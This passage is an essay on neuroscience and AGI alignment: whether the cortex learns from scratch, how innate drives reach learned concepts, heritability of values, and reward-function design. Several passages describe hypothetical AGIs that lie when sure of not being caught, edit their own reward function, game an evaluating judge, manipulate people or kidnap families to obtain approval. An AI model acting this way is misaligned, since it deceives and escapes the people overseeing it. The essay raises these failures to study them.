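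*Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (Fehrman, Morra and Naumann, 2026) instead used simulated evolution to find a compact generator that calculated connections from the neurons' positions and the animal's age. The simulated animals had to follow moving stripes or swim towards a light while their brains grew. Generators evolved at only one age usually failed at others, but those evolved at three ages often worked at the ages in between. So compact rules can keep a behaviour working in a growing brain without learning. However, these behaviours are simple reactions of the kind Byrnes assigns to the brainstem, and one of the two model brains was based on a fish.

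### From artificial networks to the cortex

The artificial networks show that some useful weights have short descriptions. They also suggest that space in the genome isn't the main obstacle. At 32 bits per number, the 1,973 numbers behind the 94% digit score take about 8 kilobytes. An innate skill of that size for each of 180 cortical areas would take 1.4 megabytes, about 0.2% of the genome.

It is harder to say whether development could use such a description. Each of the 800 units in the digit network's middle layer had its own label. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that labels get longer only slowly as a network grows, and 34 yes-or-no tags would be enough to distinguish 16 billion neurons. But every neuron would have to end up with the right combination of tags, in the same place in every animal, and its connections would have to form accurately according to those tags. If Byrnes is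 right that local wiring is random, this doesn't happen in the cortex.

Neurons of the same type might instead share a label. Genes could then set how likely one type is to connect to another, but couldn't choose between two neighbours of the same type. That might still be enough for some innate skills. Granier and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Stöckl, Lang and Maass that evolved only these probabilities in artificial networks whose units fire in pulses, as real neurons do. The resulting networks could perform simple computations and control movement without any learning.

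The shuffling test doesn't show how much skill would survive with shared labels, because it mixed up the weights much more thoroughly than shared labels would. A better test would rearrange connections only among nearby units of the same type. If the skill survived, innate weights could be useful on a coarser scale even if local wiring were random.

Even then, the result would not show that the cortex has such weights. Compact rules could also build the brainstem circuits that Byrnes already accepts as innate. Shuvaev and colleagues give a spider's web-building and a rat's fear of fox odour as examples of innate knowledge too specialised to come from simple repeated modules, but neither clearly depends on the cortex.

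### What the bottleneck leaves open

The size of the genome limits how much innate content the cortex can have, but not where that content is. For example, genes could provide a bias towards edges through a learning rule and a generator of retinal waves, as in the three-number model by Albert and colleagues. They could also provide it through an architecture in which each neuron receives input from a small patch of the image, or through molecular tags that set the weights directly. All three could easily fit in the genome, so we can't choose between them by counting bits.

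Sometimes the shortest description of a skill is a way to learn it. One of Zador's examples of a wiring rule is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This short instruction produces a highly specialised network, but carrying it out requires an enormous amount of practice. Evolution could have used the same approach for the cortex, in which case Zador's compact rules and Byrnes's learning algorithm would be two descriptions of the same thing.

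We also can't tell from the number of bits how useful the innate content is. Fifty kilobytes might produce a cortex that can do nothing at birth, one that learns unusually fast, or one that already recognises some objects. We can only distinguish these possibilities by experimenting on the cortex itself. Spare room in the genome also wouldn't solve Byrnes's problem of connecting a drive to a concept the cortex hasn't learned yet.

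## How values would be set if the cortex learns from scratch

If Byrnes is right about the cortex and engineers build an AGI on the same plan, their program would contain a reward function as well as the learning network. The reward function is code that scores what happens and so influences what the rest of the system learns to pursue. The programmers could put anything into it that they could write as code.

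### Concepts without labels

The programmers' code can refer to a camera's pixels, a bank balance or a button that a supervisor presses, because these have known addresses from the start. It can't refer to "act ethically" or "cure Alzheimer's" in this way, because the network hasn't learned those concepts yet and nobody can predict where it will store them.

In a comment on his post *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes points out that mathematical proposals tend not to specify which variables in a learned model correspond to, for example, a human or a shutdown switch.

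The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes face the same obstacle as an engineer who wants an AI to value trees and plans to write a function that counts the trees in the AI's model of the world. Before training, the engineer can't know where in the model to look. Turner thinks the human model of the world is probably in the cortex, and that the cortex probably starts out random. If so, genes can't build a circuit that fires only when a person thinks about death, and the fear of death must have some other origin. He says the same of circuits that detect thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or somebody's higher status.

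Genes can still wire up signals that come from fixed locations. For example, a detector for cute faces could take its input straight from the retina's output cells and trigger a reward. Turner infers that human values come from fairly simple innate circuits combined with a great deal of learning.

As a way around the problem, he considered that learning might put the concept of a person in roughly the same place in every brain, relative to areas such as V1, so that an innate circuit could detect it there. Turner replied that people born blind develop very different functional areas and still care about others. This reply is weaker than it looks, because Makin and Krakauer doubt that blind people's cortex reorganises so thoroughly, and blind people might come to care about others in another way. But a rough location wouldn't help much anyway, because a patch of cortex active during thoughts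 about people would be active for enemies as well as friends.

Turner estimated a 4% chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events. He raised it to 8% after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3%, partly because of an older critique of the idea of instinct. These estimates are personal guesses that depend heavily on what counts as access.

### Reaching a concept through a proxy

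Some of the strongest objections came from people who thought genes didn't need an address. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments on Turner's post that living things sought food and avoided danger long before any of them had a cortex. The control systems they used still run the body. The cortex receives signals from these systems, which is called interoception, and learns to predict them along with everything else. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon sets off some of the bodily changes of fear. Kulveit thinks a concept that matters to the body is already linked to the older circuits when it forms, so there is little left for genes to connect.

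Turner agreed that he should have discussed this. But he asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract ideas, and he didn't see how it made love for one's family easier to explain.

Cannell proposed a mechanism called proxy matching, in which a simple innate circuit roughly picks out the right thing early in life and a learned circuit gradually replaces it. His clearest example is imprinting. A newly hatched chick has an innate circuit that responds to large moving things that stay nearby. These are nearly always its parents, so the chick learns to recognise its parents in detail and ends up following only them. If a human or a glider is there at the critical time, the chick may follow them instead.

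Cannell thinks jealousy could develop in two steps. First, attraction fixes one person's attention on another. Then innate detectors for signs of interest, such as smiles, laughter and gaze direction, help pick out the idea that the other person is attracted to someone else.

Turner answered that imprinting relies on things the senses detect directly. He couldn't think of a proxy that would reliably pick out "someone's cheating me", or explain why people care so much about punishing cheats. Cannell claims only that proxies work reasonably well in a normal early environment.

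They disagree less than this suggests. Neither thinks genes contain a ready-made detector for the finished concept, and Quintin Pope, whose discussions with Turner led to the post, accepts that genes can influence learned values through the senses. So "inaccessible" is too strong if it means that genes have no influence over what people come to value. Turner's narrower claim still holds: genes influence values through a proxy and through whatever the animal happens to learn, and in an unusual environment this can produce different values than it normally would.

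The innate part could also be far smaller than the values it produces. A commenter on Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability of human values*, which criticizes this line of thought, guesses that describing the reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing an adult's desires would take millions or billions.

### How a drive could find its target

Byrnes has a more detailed proposal, which Marblestone explains in his essay for Asterisk. The Steering Subsystem can't represent ideas such as "colleague" or "admiration", but it produces signals for simpler things, such as crying, goosebumps or running away. Byrnes thinks the brain has a separate predictor for each of these signals, perhaps hundreds or thousands. He calls these predictors Thought Assessors and thinks they are mainly in the striatum.

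Each predictor receives input from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem and learns to predict its own signal. Inputs that don't improve the prediction lose their influence. The predictor can therefore learn to use the neurons for a relevant concept wherever they are, so genes don't have to specify their location.

Sympathy for an absent friend is a good example. Suppose Mia has a friend called Leo. Innate detectors in her brain respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch. When Leo is in the room, they switch on a signal that means roughly "a person is here", though they can't tell him from anybody else. A predictor learns to anticipate this signal. Activity in the neurons that have come to represent Leo helps predict it, so those neurons gain influence over the predictor.

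Later, Mia hears that Leo has broken his arm. He is miles away, so her innate detectors have nothing to respond to, but thinking about him activates the same neurons. The predictor switches the signal on, and the Steering Subsystem reacts much as if he were there.

The circuit also needs a signal of how Leo feels. Cannell suggests that innate circuits detect emotions from cues like facial expressions and tone of voice, and that the learned idea of another person's feelings becomes linked to these cues. When Mia's brain registers both that she is thinking about a friend and that he is in pain, it produces a negative reward, which Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward. This gives Mia a reason to help Leo, although no gene refers to him or to broken arms.

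The prediction has to feed into the reward itself. Byrnes explains why in *Reward Function Design*, using the example of a spider. Suppose an innate circuit punishes only the sight of a big spider. Someone who sees one and then closes their eyes may still feel uneasy for a while, because the thought of a hidden spider resembles the sight of one. But no punishment follows, so the brain soon learns that hidden spiders are fine. Similarly, if only visible suffering were punished, Mia would learn that she could feel better by leaving the room.

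Marblestone's best evidence that rewards can depend on learned content comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises until its own matches. Its dopamine neurons, which carry a kind of reward signal, respond to how close each note comes to the remembered song. When the bird sings to a mate instead of practising, the same circuits stop sending corrections. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, and this fits the idea of many separate predictors.

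The circuit for human sympathy is still a conjecture. Marblestone says neither the biology nor the algorithms are fully worked out, and he thinks testing the theory would take huge brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

### What designers could choose

Byrnes published two posts on reward functions in December 2025. The one for a general audience, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, uses the game-playing program AlphaZero to show how much a program's behavior can depend on a few characters of code. AlphaZero becomes superhuman at winning Othello if it receives +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and superhuman at losing if a programmer swaps the two numbers.

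Designers would also choose which human drives to copy. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes says that schadenfreude and picking fights probably come from one innate circuit, and compassion for friends from another. Designers could then set the first to zero and the second above the human range. They could also remove envy if it has its own circuit. Byrnes expects side effects, and warns that other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

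An AGI without social drives wouldn't pick up human kindness from its surroundings. Byrnes observes that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, sometimes with gruesome results. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he adds that MuZero, another game-playing program, would act at random forever if its reward function always returned zero, and would never start fighting for justice.

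*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* is more hopeful, suggesting that a mind that constantly simulates other people may already have a weak drive to give them what they want. Byrnes's spider argument is a reply to this. An AGI might at first react to a person's pain as it does to its own, because the two look similar in its model, but if no reward supported the reaction, further learning would remove it. The reply is convincing for a system that keeps learning from reward for a long time, but less so for one that stops early or acts on its first reactions before they fade.

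Even a designer who knew exactly which goal to aim for would have only indirect influence over what the AGI ended up wanting. For example, a reward function meant to punish lying can do so only when the lie is detected, so in practice it punishes getting caught. Byrnes thinks this problem affects every "behaviorist" reward function, his term for one that depends only on an AI's visible actions and their effects. An AGI trained this way could learn to lie whenever it was sure of getting away with it.

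Learned goals can also diverge from the reward function. Many people avoid an addictive drug even though their innate reward system would strongly reward taking it, and some addicts take medicines that block the drug's pleasure. We admire such choices in people, but a programmer would have reason to worry about an AGI that disagreed with its reward function and so edited it.

More training isn't a simple fix for this, because it may fit the AGI's goals too closely to the reward function, including its errors. In Byrnes's example, an AGI rewarded for positive human feedback kidnaps people's families to make sure it gets that feedback. Designers could stop shaping the AGI's desires at some point, but then its goals would depend on the order in which it happened to learn things, and nobody could be sure how those goals would extend to new situations.

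Finally, designers would control only the early part of the training environment. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release, and Byrnes compares its makers to parents whose grown-up children move to a distant city and adopt whatever habits suit them there. He starts by assuming that the AGI's innate drives and the real world would matter in the long run, and that its "childhood" would not. But he adds that an AGI might do something irreversible, or rewrite itself to lock in its early desires, before the effects of its childhood wore off.

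### Two paths

Byrnes sees two broad ways to build a brain-like AGI that people could trust. On the "Controlled AGI" path, designers decide what the AGI should be trying to do, such as designing a better solar cell without causing a disaster, and shape its motivation to match. On the "Social-instinct AGI" path, designers work out which innate drives lead people to behave well, then edit those drives and install them in the AGI. The designers wouldn't know the AGI's exact goals, so their confidence in it would come from understanding the process that produced those goals.

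The unlabelled-concept problem is most severe on the Controlled path. Byrnes once sketched an AGI that scores every plan on two questions, whether it will lead to lots of paperclips (a standard toy goal) and whether humans will remain in control. This would work only if someone could find "humans will remain in control" in the AGI's learned model. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he says he doesn't know how to install a complicated goal that people can describe only in words. He does have ideas for goals that are simple or concrete, goals that an immediate measurement can check, and goals about people's feelings.

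He now says he is much more pessimistic about the Controlled path. The Social-instinct path at least has a working example, since people sometimes treat each other well. But designers couldn't assume that an AGI with the same drives would behave like a person. It would probably grow up without a human body or community, and it might have ten times as many neurons. Neuroscientists might also have worked out only a fraction of the relevant circuits. Designers would therefore need a detailed theory, which nobody has yet, of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral intuitions.

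The 2026 post proposes keeping two drives, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Approval Reward makes people enjoy being thought well of by those they like or admire. Sympathy Reward alone could be disastrous, because a powerful AGI might maximise human pleasure by strapping everyone to a table and drugging them. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward would counteract this. In people, Approval Reward develops into pride, respect for other people's wishes and a habit of following social norms.

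He worries that an AGI might sympathize with teddy bears, or fail to sympathize with humans. He also worries that people are honest partly because they might get caught lying, a restraint that would disappear for an AGI far more powerful than anyone who could catch it. After arguing both sides, he concludes that honesty can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the motivation develops in the right way. Much of his evidence is introspection about his own honesty, which is weak evidence of how a very different mind would behave.

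Byrnes tentatively favours building a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" and letting it work out what to do next. He thinks people can come to take pride in something because those they admire value it, or because they intensely enjoyed it from the start. He attributes his own devotion to finding and sharing the truth largely to early enjoyment, and hopes to give an AGI the same trait in the same way. Designers would therefore influence the AGI's honesty indirectly, by writing a drive that made figuring things out enjoyable and hoping that it grew into a pride in honesty.

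Marblestone is sympathetic to this programme. He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have hardly explored which training signals to use, and that they have the most to learn from the brain about these signals. He suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. He mentions Geoffrey Hinton's hope that AI could have something like the maternal instinct, which lets a baby strongly influence a more capable adult. Marblestone thinks Byrnes's framework could turn this hope into a research programme, but he cautions that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence.

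Copying human instincts may not be necessary. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives, whatever concepts they involve, need only produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. It acknowledges that some standard worries remain. For instance, an AI with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its other principles happen to allow.

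### Finding the concepts afterwards

If programmers can't refer to a concept before training, they might find it afterwards through interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network represent. Byrnes supports this research but doesn't think it can solve the problem alone, and *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives four reasons. Some learned knowledge may be impossible to put into words, like the thousands of small habits of a charismatic salesperson. Researchers might decipher one entry in the model by careful study, but there are millions of entries. The AGI keeps learning, so its model and desires keep changing. And a company that keeps pausing its AGI to study it may lose to a competitor that doesn't.

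The last two are practical problems, and engineers have an advantage over genes in solving them, because an artificial network can be copied exactly, whereas every brain grows its own model. If researchers located the concept of honesty in one trained network, they could attach a reward to it at the same place in every copy. This would work only as long as further learning didn't move or alter the concept, so Byrnes's third reason is the most serious objection to this plan.

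Byrnes's own approach also depends on a crude form of interpretability. Predictors in Mia's brain detect from her learned model that she is thinking about a friend, and they signal this to the reward system. He thinks all of the brain's social and moral drives work this way, and that this makes them different from behaviorist rewards. A reward function with even rough access to an AGI's thoughts might be able to punish the intention to deceive, as well as the lies that somebody notices.

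### How much depends on the cortex

The argument requires only that a system learns its important concepts and that nobody can predict where they will end up. It doesn't require cortical uniformity. If the cortex ran thousands of different learning algorithms, a programmer would be no better able to predict where any of them would put the concept of Alzheimer's disease. The argument also doesn't strictly require learning from scratch, which Turner says in a footnote is sufficient for his conclusion but not necessary. A visual cortex that started with edge detectors would still have no innate location for "act ethically".

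This is true of any large learned model, including a language model. But a commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points out that developers already train language models with written principles, which a second language model interprets to produce the reward. The designers of a brain-like AGI could do the same. Their code could use a language model to check whether an action was ethical, so the claim that no programmer can write code that refers to "act ethically" is now too strong.

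The harder problem would remain, because a language model that judged only the AGI's actions would be another behaviorist reward function, and the AGI might learn to satisfy the judge instead of acting ethically. Byrnes credits the good behaviour of today's language models mostly to their imitation of human writing, and doesn't expect the same from a system that learns mainly from reward. The same commenter partly disagrees, arguing that training by reward already does much to select which imitated behaviours a language model shows. If that is right, the two kinds of system have more in common than Byrnes thinks, and research on reward functions would be useful for both.

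The neuroscience matters more for how much engineers can learn from the human example. If the cortex learns from scratch, ordinary kindness is evidence that a fairly small set of innate circuits can attach to learned concepts well enough to make most people care about one another. Engineers could hope to copy those circuits without copying the contents of a human cortex. They would have less reason to hope for this if kindness also relied on structure that genes build into the cortex.

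## How values would be set if the cortex carries innate priors

Pope and Turner expanded the idea that genes can't refer to learned concepts into an account of human values called shard theory. In this theory, simple innate rewards gradually build many habits of thought, each active in particular situations, and these habits are our values.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that this comes close to a blank slate theory and conflicts with decades of research on twins and families. Identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do in their politics, religion, moral judgements and tastes in food. Sharing a household seems to matter much less. If values came from a few simple rewards that everybody shares, Miller would expect upbringing to explain most of the differences between people, and the influence of genes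 to shrink after birth. He reports that it often grows. For example, genes explain about 20% of the variation in intelligence among infants and about 80% among adults. He adds that genetic differences affect the structure of the whole cortex, including its long-range connections and the insulation around its fibres.

### How heritable values are

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is due to genetic differences. Researchers usually estimate it from twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. In the simplest model, identical twins correlate at A + C and fraternal twins at ½A + C, where A is the contribution of genes and C is that of the environment the twins share. The difference is ½A, so doubling it gives the heritability.

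*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites earlier studies that put the heritability of authoritarianism, which includes a preference for obedience and convention, at 30% to 50%. For social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others, the average is about 30%. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all published twin studies of values, found significant heritability estimates from 24.5% to 85.7%, with generally weaker effects of the shared family environment. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* gives an average heritability of about 50% for behavioural traits in general, so these figures are not unusual.

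The exact percentages depend heavily on the model. In an earlier German study that Kandler and colleagues cite, identical twins correlated at 0.88 in authoritarianism and fraternal twins at 0.60, which gives a heritability of 56%. For social dominance the correlations were 0.66 and 0.62, and the same calculation gives only 8%. But people tend to marry partners with similar attitudes, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically, so the calculation underestimates the influence of genes.

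Twins can also influence each other. In *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026) studied the part of people's earnings that depends on which firm employs them. The heritability of that part fell substantially when they left out twin pairs who worked at the same firm.

In their own study of 1,440 German families, Kandler and colleagues compared twins aged about 15, 21 and 27. They expected the genetic share of variation to rise with age, as Miller's argument suggests, but found no significant rise for either attitude. They may have missed a real rise, because the study had limited statistical power and measured each attitude with only four questions. About 17% of the variation in authoritarianism came from parents passing on both their genes and a home environment that reflected those genes. So values are clearly heritable, but the evidence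 that they become more heritable with age is weaker.

### Replies to Miller

Cannell replied in the comments on *The heritability of human values* that most connections in the cortex and cerebellum are random at birth, and that genes set only the broad pattern of the wiring. He considers the evidence overwhelming and thinks it outweighs anything from behaviour genetics or developmental psychology. He is too confident, because recordings from inexperienced animals are compatible with some genetic arrangement of local connections. But his position doesn't conflict with the twin data, since genes can affect behaviour by very indirect routes, as when playing basketball is probably heritable because height is.

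Cannell also argued that babies show hardly any fear of the many things that could kill them, so people must learn most of their fears. Another commenter pointed out that human babies are born early for a mammal of our size and lifespan, after nine months instead of about 21. Their fearlessness may just mean that their brains are unfinished.

Byrnes accepts both the twin evidence and the random starting weights, and argues in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023) that learning from random weights would naturally produce the twin results. People inherit different reward functions and go on learning throughout their lives. As they change jobs, make friends and fall in love, they try out many ways of thinking and living, and keep the ones their own reward function favours. Identical twins have similar reward functions, so they tend to end up with similar values.

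Parents have much less control over what a child finds rewarding. They might praise a child a few times a day for behaviour they can see, and the child might not enjoy the praise. If the child's brain rewards defiant thoughts, it could do so 3,000 times a day, as each one occurs.

Replying to Miller, Byrnes imagined a girl with an innate leaning towards authoritarianism who never hears an argument for it during a sheltered childhood. As an adult she meets such arguments and finds them appealing, so the influence of her genes grows with age. This explanation shows how learned values could be heritable in principle, but Byrnes admits that he doesn't know what kind of reward function could make authoritarian ideas appealing.

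Some of the disagreement was about words. Miller counts any adaptation that helps an animal stay alive, such as the extra eyes jumping spiders use to spot predators behind them, as a way of encoding a fear of death. Turner accepts that evolution produced many such adaptations, but his claim is only about circuits that detect thoughts of death. One of the researchers behind shard theory even guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values.

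### What heritability can't locate

In *Heritability* (2025), Byrnes points out that genes cause people to have two arms, yet the number of arms is hardly heritable, because most people who are missing an arm lost it in an accident. Divorce is heritable, though nobody supposes the genome contains instructions for it. He also repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, in which a society starves and bullies red-haired children, so genes for red hair look like genes for low intelligence.

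The same problem arises with values. Suppose that identical twins correlate at 0.5 in sympathy and fraternal twins at 0.25, so that it is 50% heritable. The genes responsible might strengthen a reward signal from the hypothalamus or change how fast an area of cortex learns. They might give some people a better innate detector for sad faces in the cortex. Or they might make some children look more appealing, so that other people treat them kindly and they learn to be kind in return. Any of these mechanisms could produce the same correlations. And if everybody had the same innate detector for sad faces, it would add nothing to heritability, however important it was.

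Comparing twin studies with DNA studies doesn't help either. For some traits, twin studies suggest a heritability of about 50%, while methods that add up the effects of individual genetic variants suggest 5% or less. Byrnes thinks interactions between genes explain most of this gap for personality, although a commenter replied that researchers have looked for such interactions and found little. A long chain from genes through drives and learning to adult values could well produce such interactions, but so could the growth of a complicated innate circuit.

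Miller's evidence about brain structure is more relevant, because it at least concerns the cortex. Turner replied that genes can influence which areas get more insulation without specifying how to recognise a dog or how boldly to flirt. Large-scale connections are like the architecture of an artificial network, and insulation is probably closer to a hyperparameter. The direction of causation is also uncertain. If someone's innate drives lead them to practise the violin for 20 years, their cortex will change, and an identical twin with the same drives may show the same change.

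A better test would alter a gene in one part of the brain at a time. If a variant that makes mice more sociable still did so when active only in the hypothalamus, the difference wouldn't need to be in the cortex. If the variant had this effect only when active in the cortex, researchers could ask whether it changed how the cortex learns or a circuit it starts with.

### Concept templates

The most convenient innate content for an AGI designer would be a concept template. This is a group of cortical neurons, in the same place in every individual, that respond to something important, such as a face, before any learning. An engineer could build the equivalent by setting the weights of one block of an artificial network before training. The reward function could then use that block's output from the start of training, just as it can use a camera's pixels.

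The engineer would still have to decide whether the block should keep learning. If its weights stay fixed, it keeps its meaning but remains crude, and it may respond to dolls and photographs as well as people. If it learns, it may come to distinguish people from dolls, but it may also drift until it responds to something else. The engineer could also keep the block fixed and use it to train a predictor that finds the relevant learned concepts, as in Byrnes's account of drives. But the block could then just as well be in the brainstem, so putting it in the cortex would add little control.

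Turner uses the fear of death to explain what is at stake. If genes can build a circuit for thoughts of death, designers might be able to copy the method. If genes can't, people must come to fear death in some other way, which designers would also want to understand. If genes can do it only with some advantage that engineers lack, not much would follow for AI. Turner thinks it most likely that genes can't build such a circuit at all.

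The last possibility deserves some weight, because genes do have such an advantage. Miller observes that genes build brains in environments whose main features recur in every generation. A crude face template works well for a baby who mostly sees parents and siblings. An AGI, however, might spend most of its time in situations no earlier system has met.

Templates would also be limited to things with a recognisable appearance. Turner imagines frogs that learn to expect death from a certain kind of undercurrent, even though they can't sense it directly. Evolution couldn't give them a template for the undercurrent itself, and could at best make them avoid waters where such currents are common. Honesty presents a similar problem, since a true statement and a well-told lie can look the same.

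To show that the cortex contains templates, researchers would have to find a patch that responds to the same category in every newborn, and rule out that spontaneous activity had trained it. The closest result so far is the finding of visual categories in two-month-old infants, but nobody has shown that these categories are innate or linked them to what the infants want.

### Area-specific settings

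Genes could instead give each cortical area its own learning rate, its own mixture of neurons or, as Marblestone suggests in his essay for Asterisk, its own cost function. Byrnes's hypothesis allows all three.

Fear of snakes illustrates how an innate bias can affect what people learn without determining it. Psychologists once thought that humans were specially prepared to learn this fear. According to a review that a commenter on *Heritability* quotes, people rarely learn to fear snakes any faster than other things. A few experiments suggested that the fear was slower to fade, but most came from a single laboratory.

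The innate part seems to be attention. Infants aged six to nine months show a larger drop in heart rate when they watch snakes than when they watch elephants, which indicates interest rather than fear. Someone who keeps noticing snakes has more chances to learn that they are dangerous, which may be why phobias of snakes are more common than phobias of electrical sockets. But the same bias could just as easily help someone become fond of snakes. The bias may also be in the brainstem, so it is better as an illustration of the principle than as evidence that the cortex has innate settings.

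A designer could similarly make an AGI pay close attention to human distress, or reserve a large part of its network for modelling people. The AGI would probably become good at understanding what people feel. It might use that understanding to comfort them or to manipulate them, depending on what it found rewarding.

One setting might also affect many values at once. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, used a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, to predict how prone people were to negative emotions. They then compared the score with people's values, using a standard model that arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The association between the score and the values rose and fell in a smooth wave around the circle, roughly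 as expected if the genes affected a general temperament that made some values more attractive and their opposites less so. That temperament could come from the hypothalamus and brainstem instead of the cortex, but either way, a change meant to make an AGI more cautious could also alter many of its other values.

Developmental evidence supports this case more than the other two. Cortical areas differ in their proportions of neuron types and in when their synapses form, and continuing genetic instructions help keep the prefrontal cortex distinct from the motor cortex. Researchers haven't yet traced any of these differences to a difference in values. To do so, they would need to change one setting in one area, raise the animals normally, and find a consistent change in what the animals wanted.

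Engineers could do the equivalent experiment far more easily by giving two copies of an AGI the same training with only one setting changed, which nobody can do with a child. They would learn a lot about the setting's typical effect, but that effect might differ in a larger system or after years of further learning.

### Value-laden circuits

The cortex might also contain circuits that recognise something and push the animal towards or away from it before any learning. If Cosmides and Tooby's specialised mechanisms are in the cortex, many of them would probably work this way. Some of what makes people kind or cruel would then be in the cortex's starting weights.

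A team that reproduced only the cortex's learning algorithm would leave these circuits out. Even if the team copied the hypothalamic circuits for compassion correctly and gave the AGI a good upbringing, the AGI might turn out indifferent to people, because human compassion might also rely on unknown cortical circuits. This would be a serious problem for Byrnes's Social-instinct path, which assumes that designers can find the important drives outside the cortex.

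The opposite mistake is to copy too much. If engineers had a complete wiring map of a newborn's brain, they might be able to run a copy of the brain on a computer long before they understood it. The copy would include any innate tendencies towards jealousy, revenge or dominance, wherever they were stored. Switching off a circuit for aggression in the copied hypothalamus wouldn't help if a second circuit in the cortex did much the same thing.

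Miller's evidence matters whichever part of the brain is responsible. People differ genetically in how much they favour authority or the dominance of their own group, so a copied brain would have its donor's leanings. Byrnes also agrees with Miller that some drives appear late in development, and thinks that the innate reward function itself changes, for example when sex drive increases at puberty. A copied design could therefore behave well through months of testing and then change on a schedule its makers had never noticed.

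If the cortex learns from scratch, engineers who copied a brain's design would still have to look for unwanted drives, but they could concentrate on the part outside the Learning Subsystem, which Byrnes puts at less than 10% of the brain. They would have to search the cortex too if it contains value-laden circuits, and that would be much harder because its neurons look so similar from place to place.

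The best evidence for cortical circuits that produce innate preferences comes from the cortical amygdala, which mice need for their innate reactions to odours, but researchers have found nothing comparable in the isocortex. The brainstem controls most newborn behaviour, which counts against circuits that are active at birth but not against ones that mature later. To test for later-maturing circuits, experimenters would have to raise animals to maturity without the relevant experience, then silence one patch of isocortex and see whether an innate preference disappeared.

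### What each case predicts

Real brains could combine several of these cases. The predictions below are inferences from the arguments above, since nobody has built a brain-like AGI.

| The cortex | What designers could set | What they could inspect | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from scratch, with no important differences between areas | The reward function, the general learning rule and architecture, and the early training | The reward code from the start, but the AGI's concepts only after it has learned them | The AGI comes to want something that merely went along with reward during training |
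| Has concept templates | All of the above, plus prepared blocks with rewards attached to them | What each block responds to at the start, and whether this changes later | A block is too crude or drifts, so the AGI cares about imitations of the intended thing |
| Has area-specific settings | How readily each part of the network learns, and what kind of pattern it favours | The settings themselves, and their typical effects in trained copies | The AGI understands people very well but doesn't care about them |
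| Has value-laden circuits | Which circuits to include, once someone has identified them | The wiring from the start, but its purpose only after much research, and late-acting drives perhaps not until they appear | Designers leave out a circuit that kindness needs, or copy a drive they didn't want |
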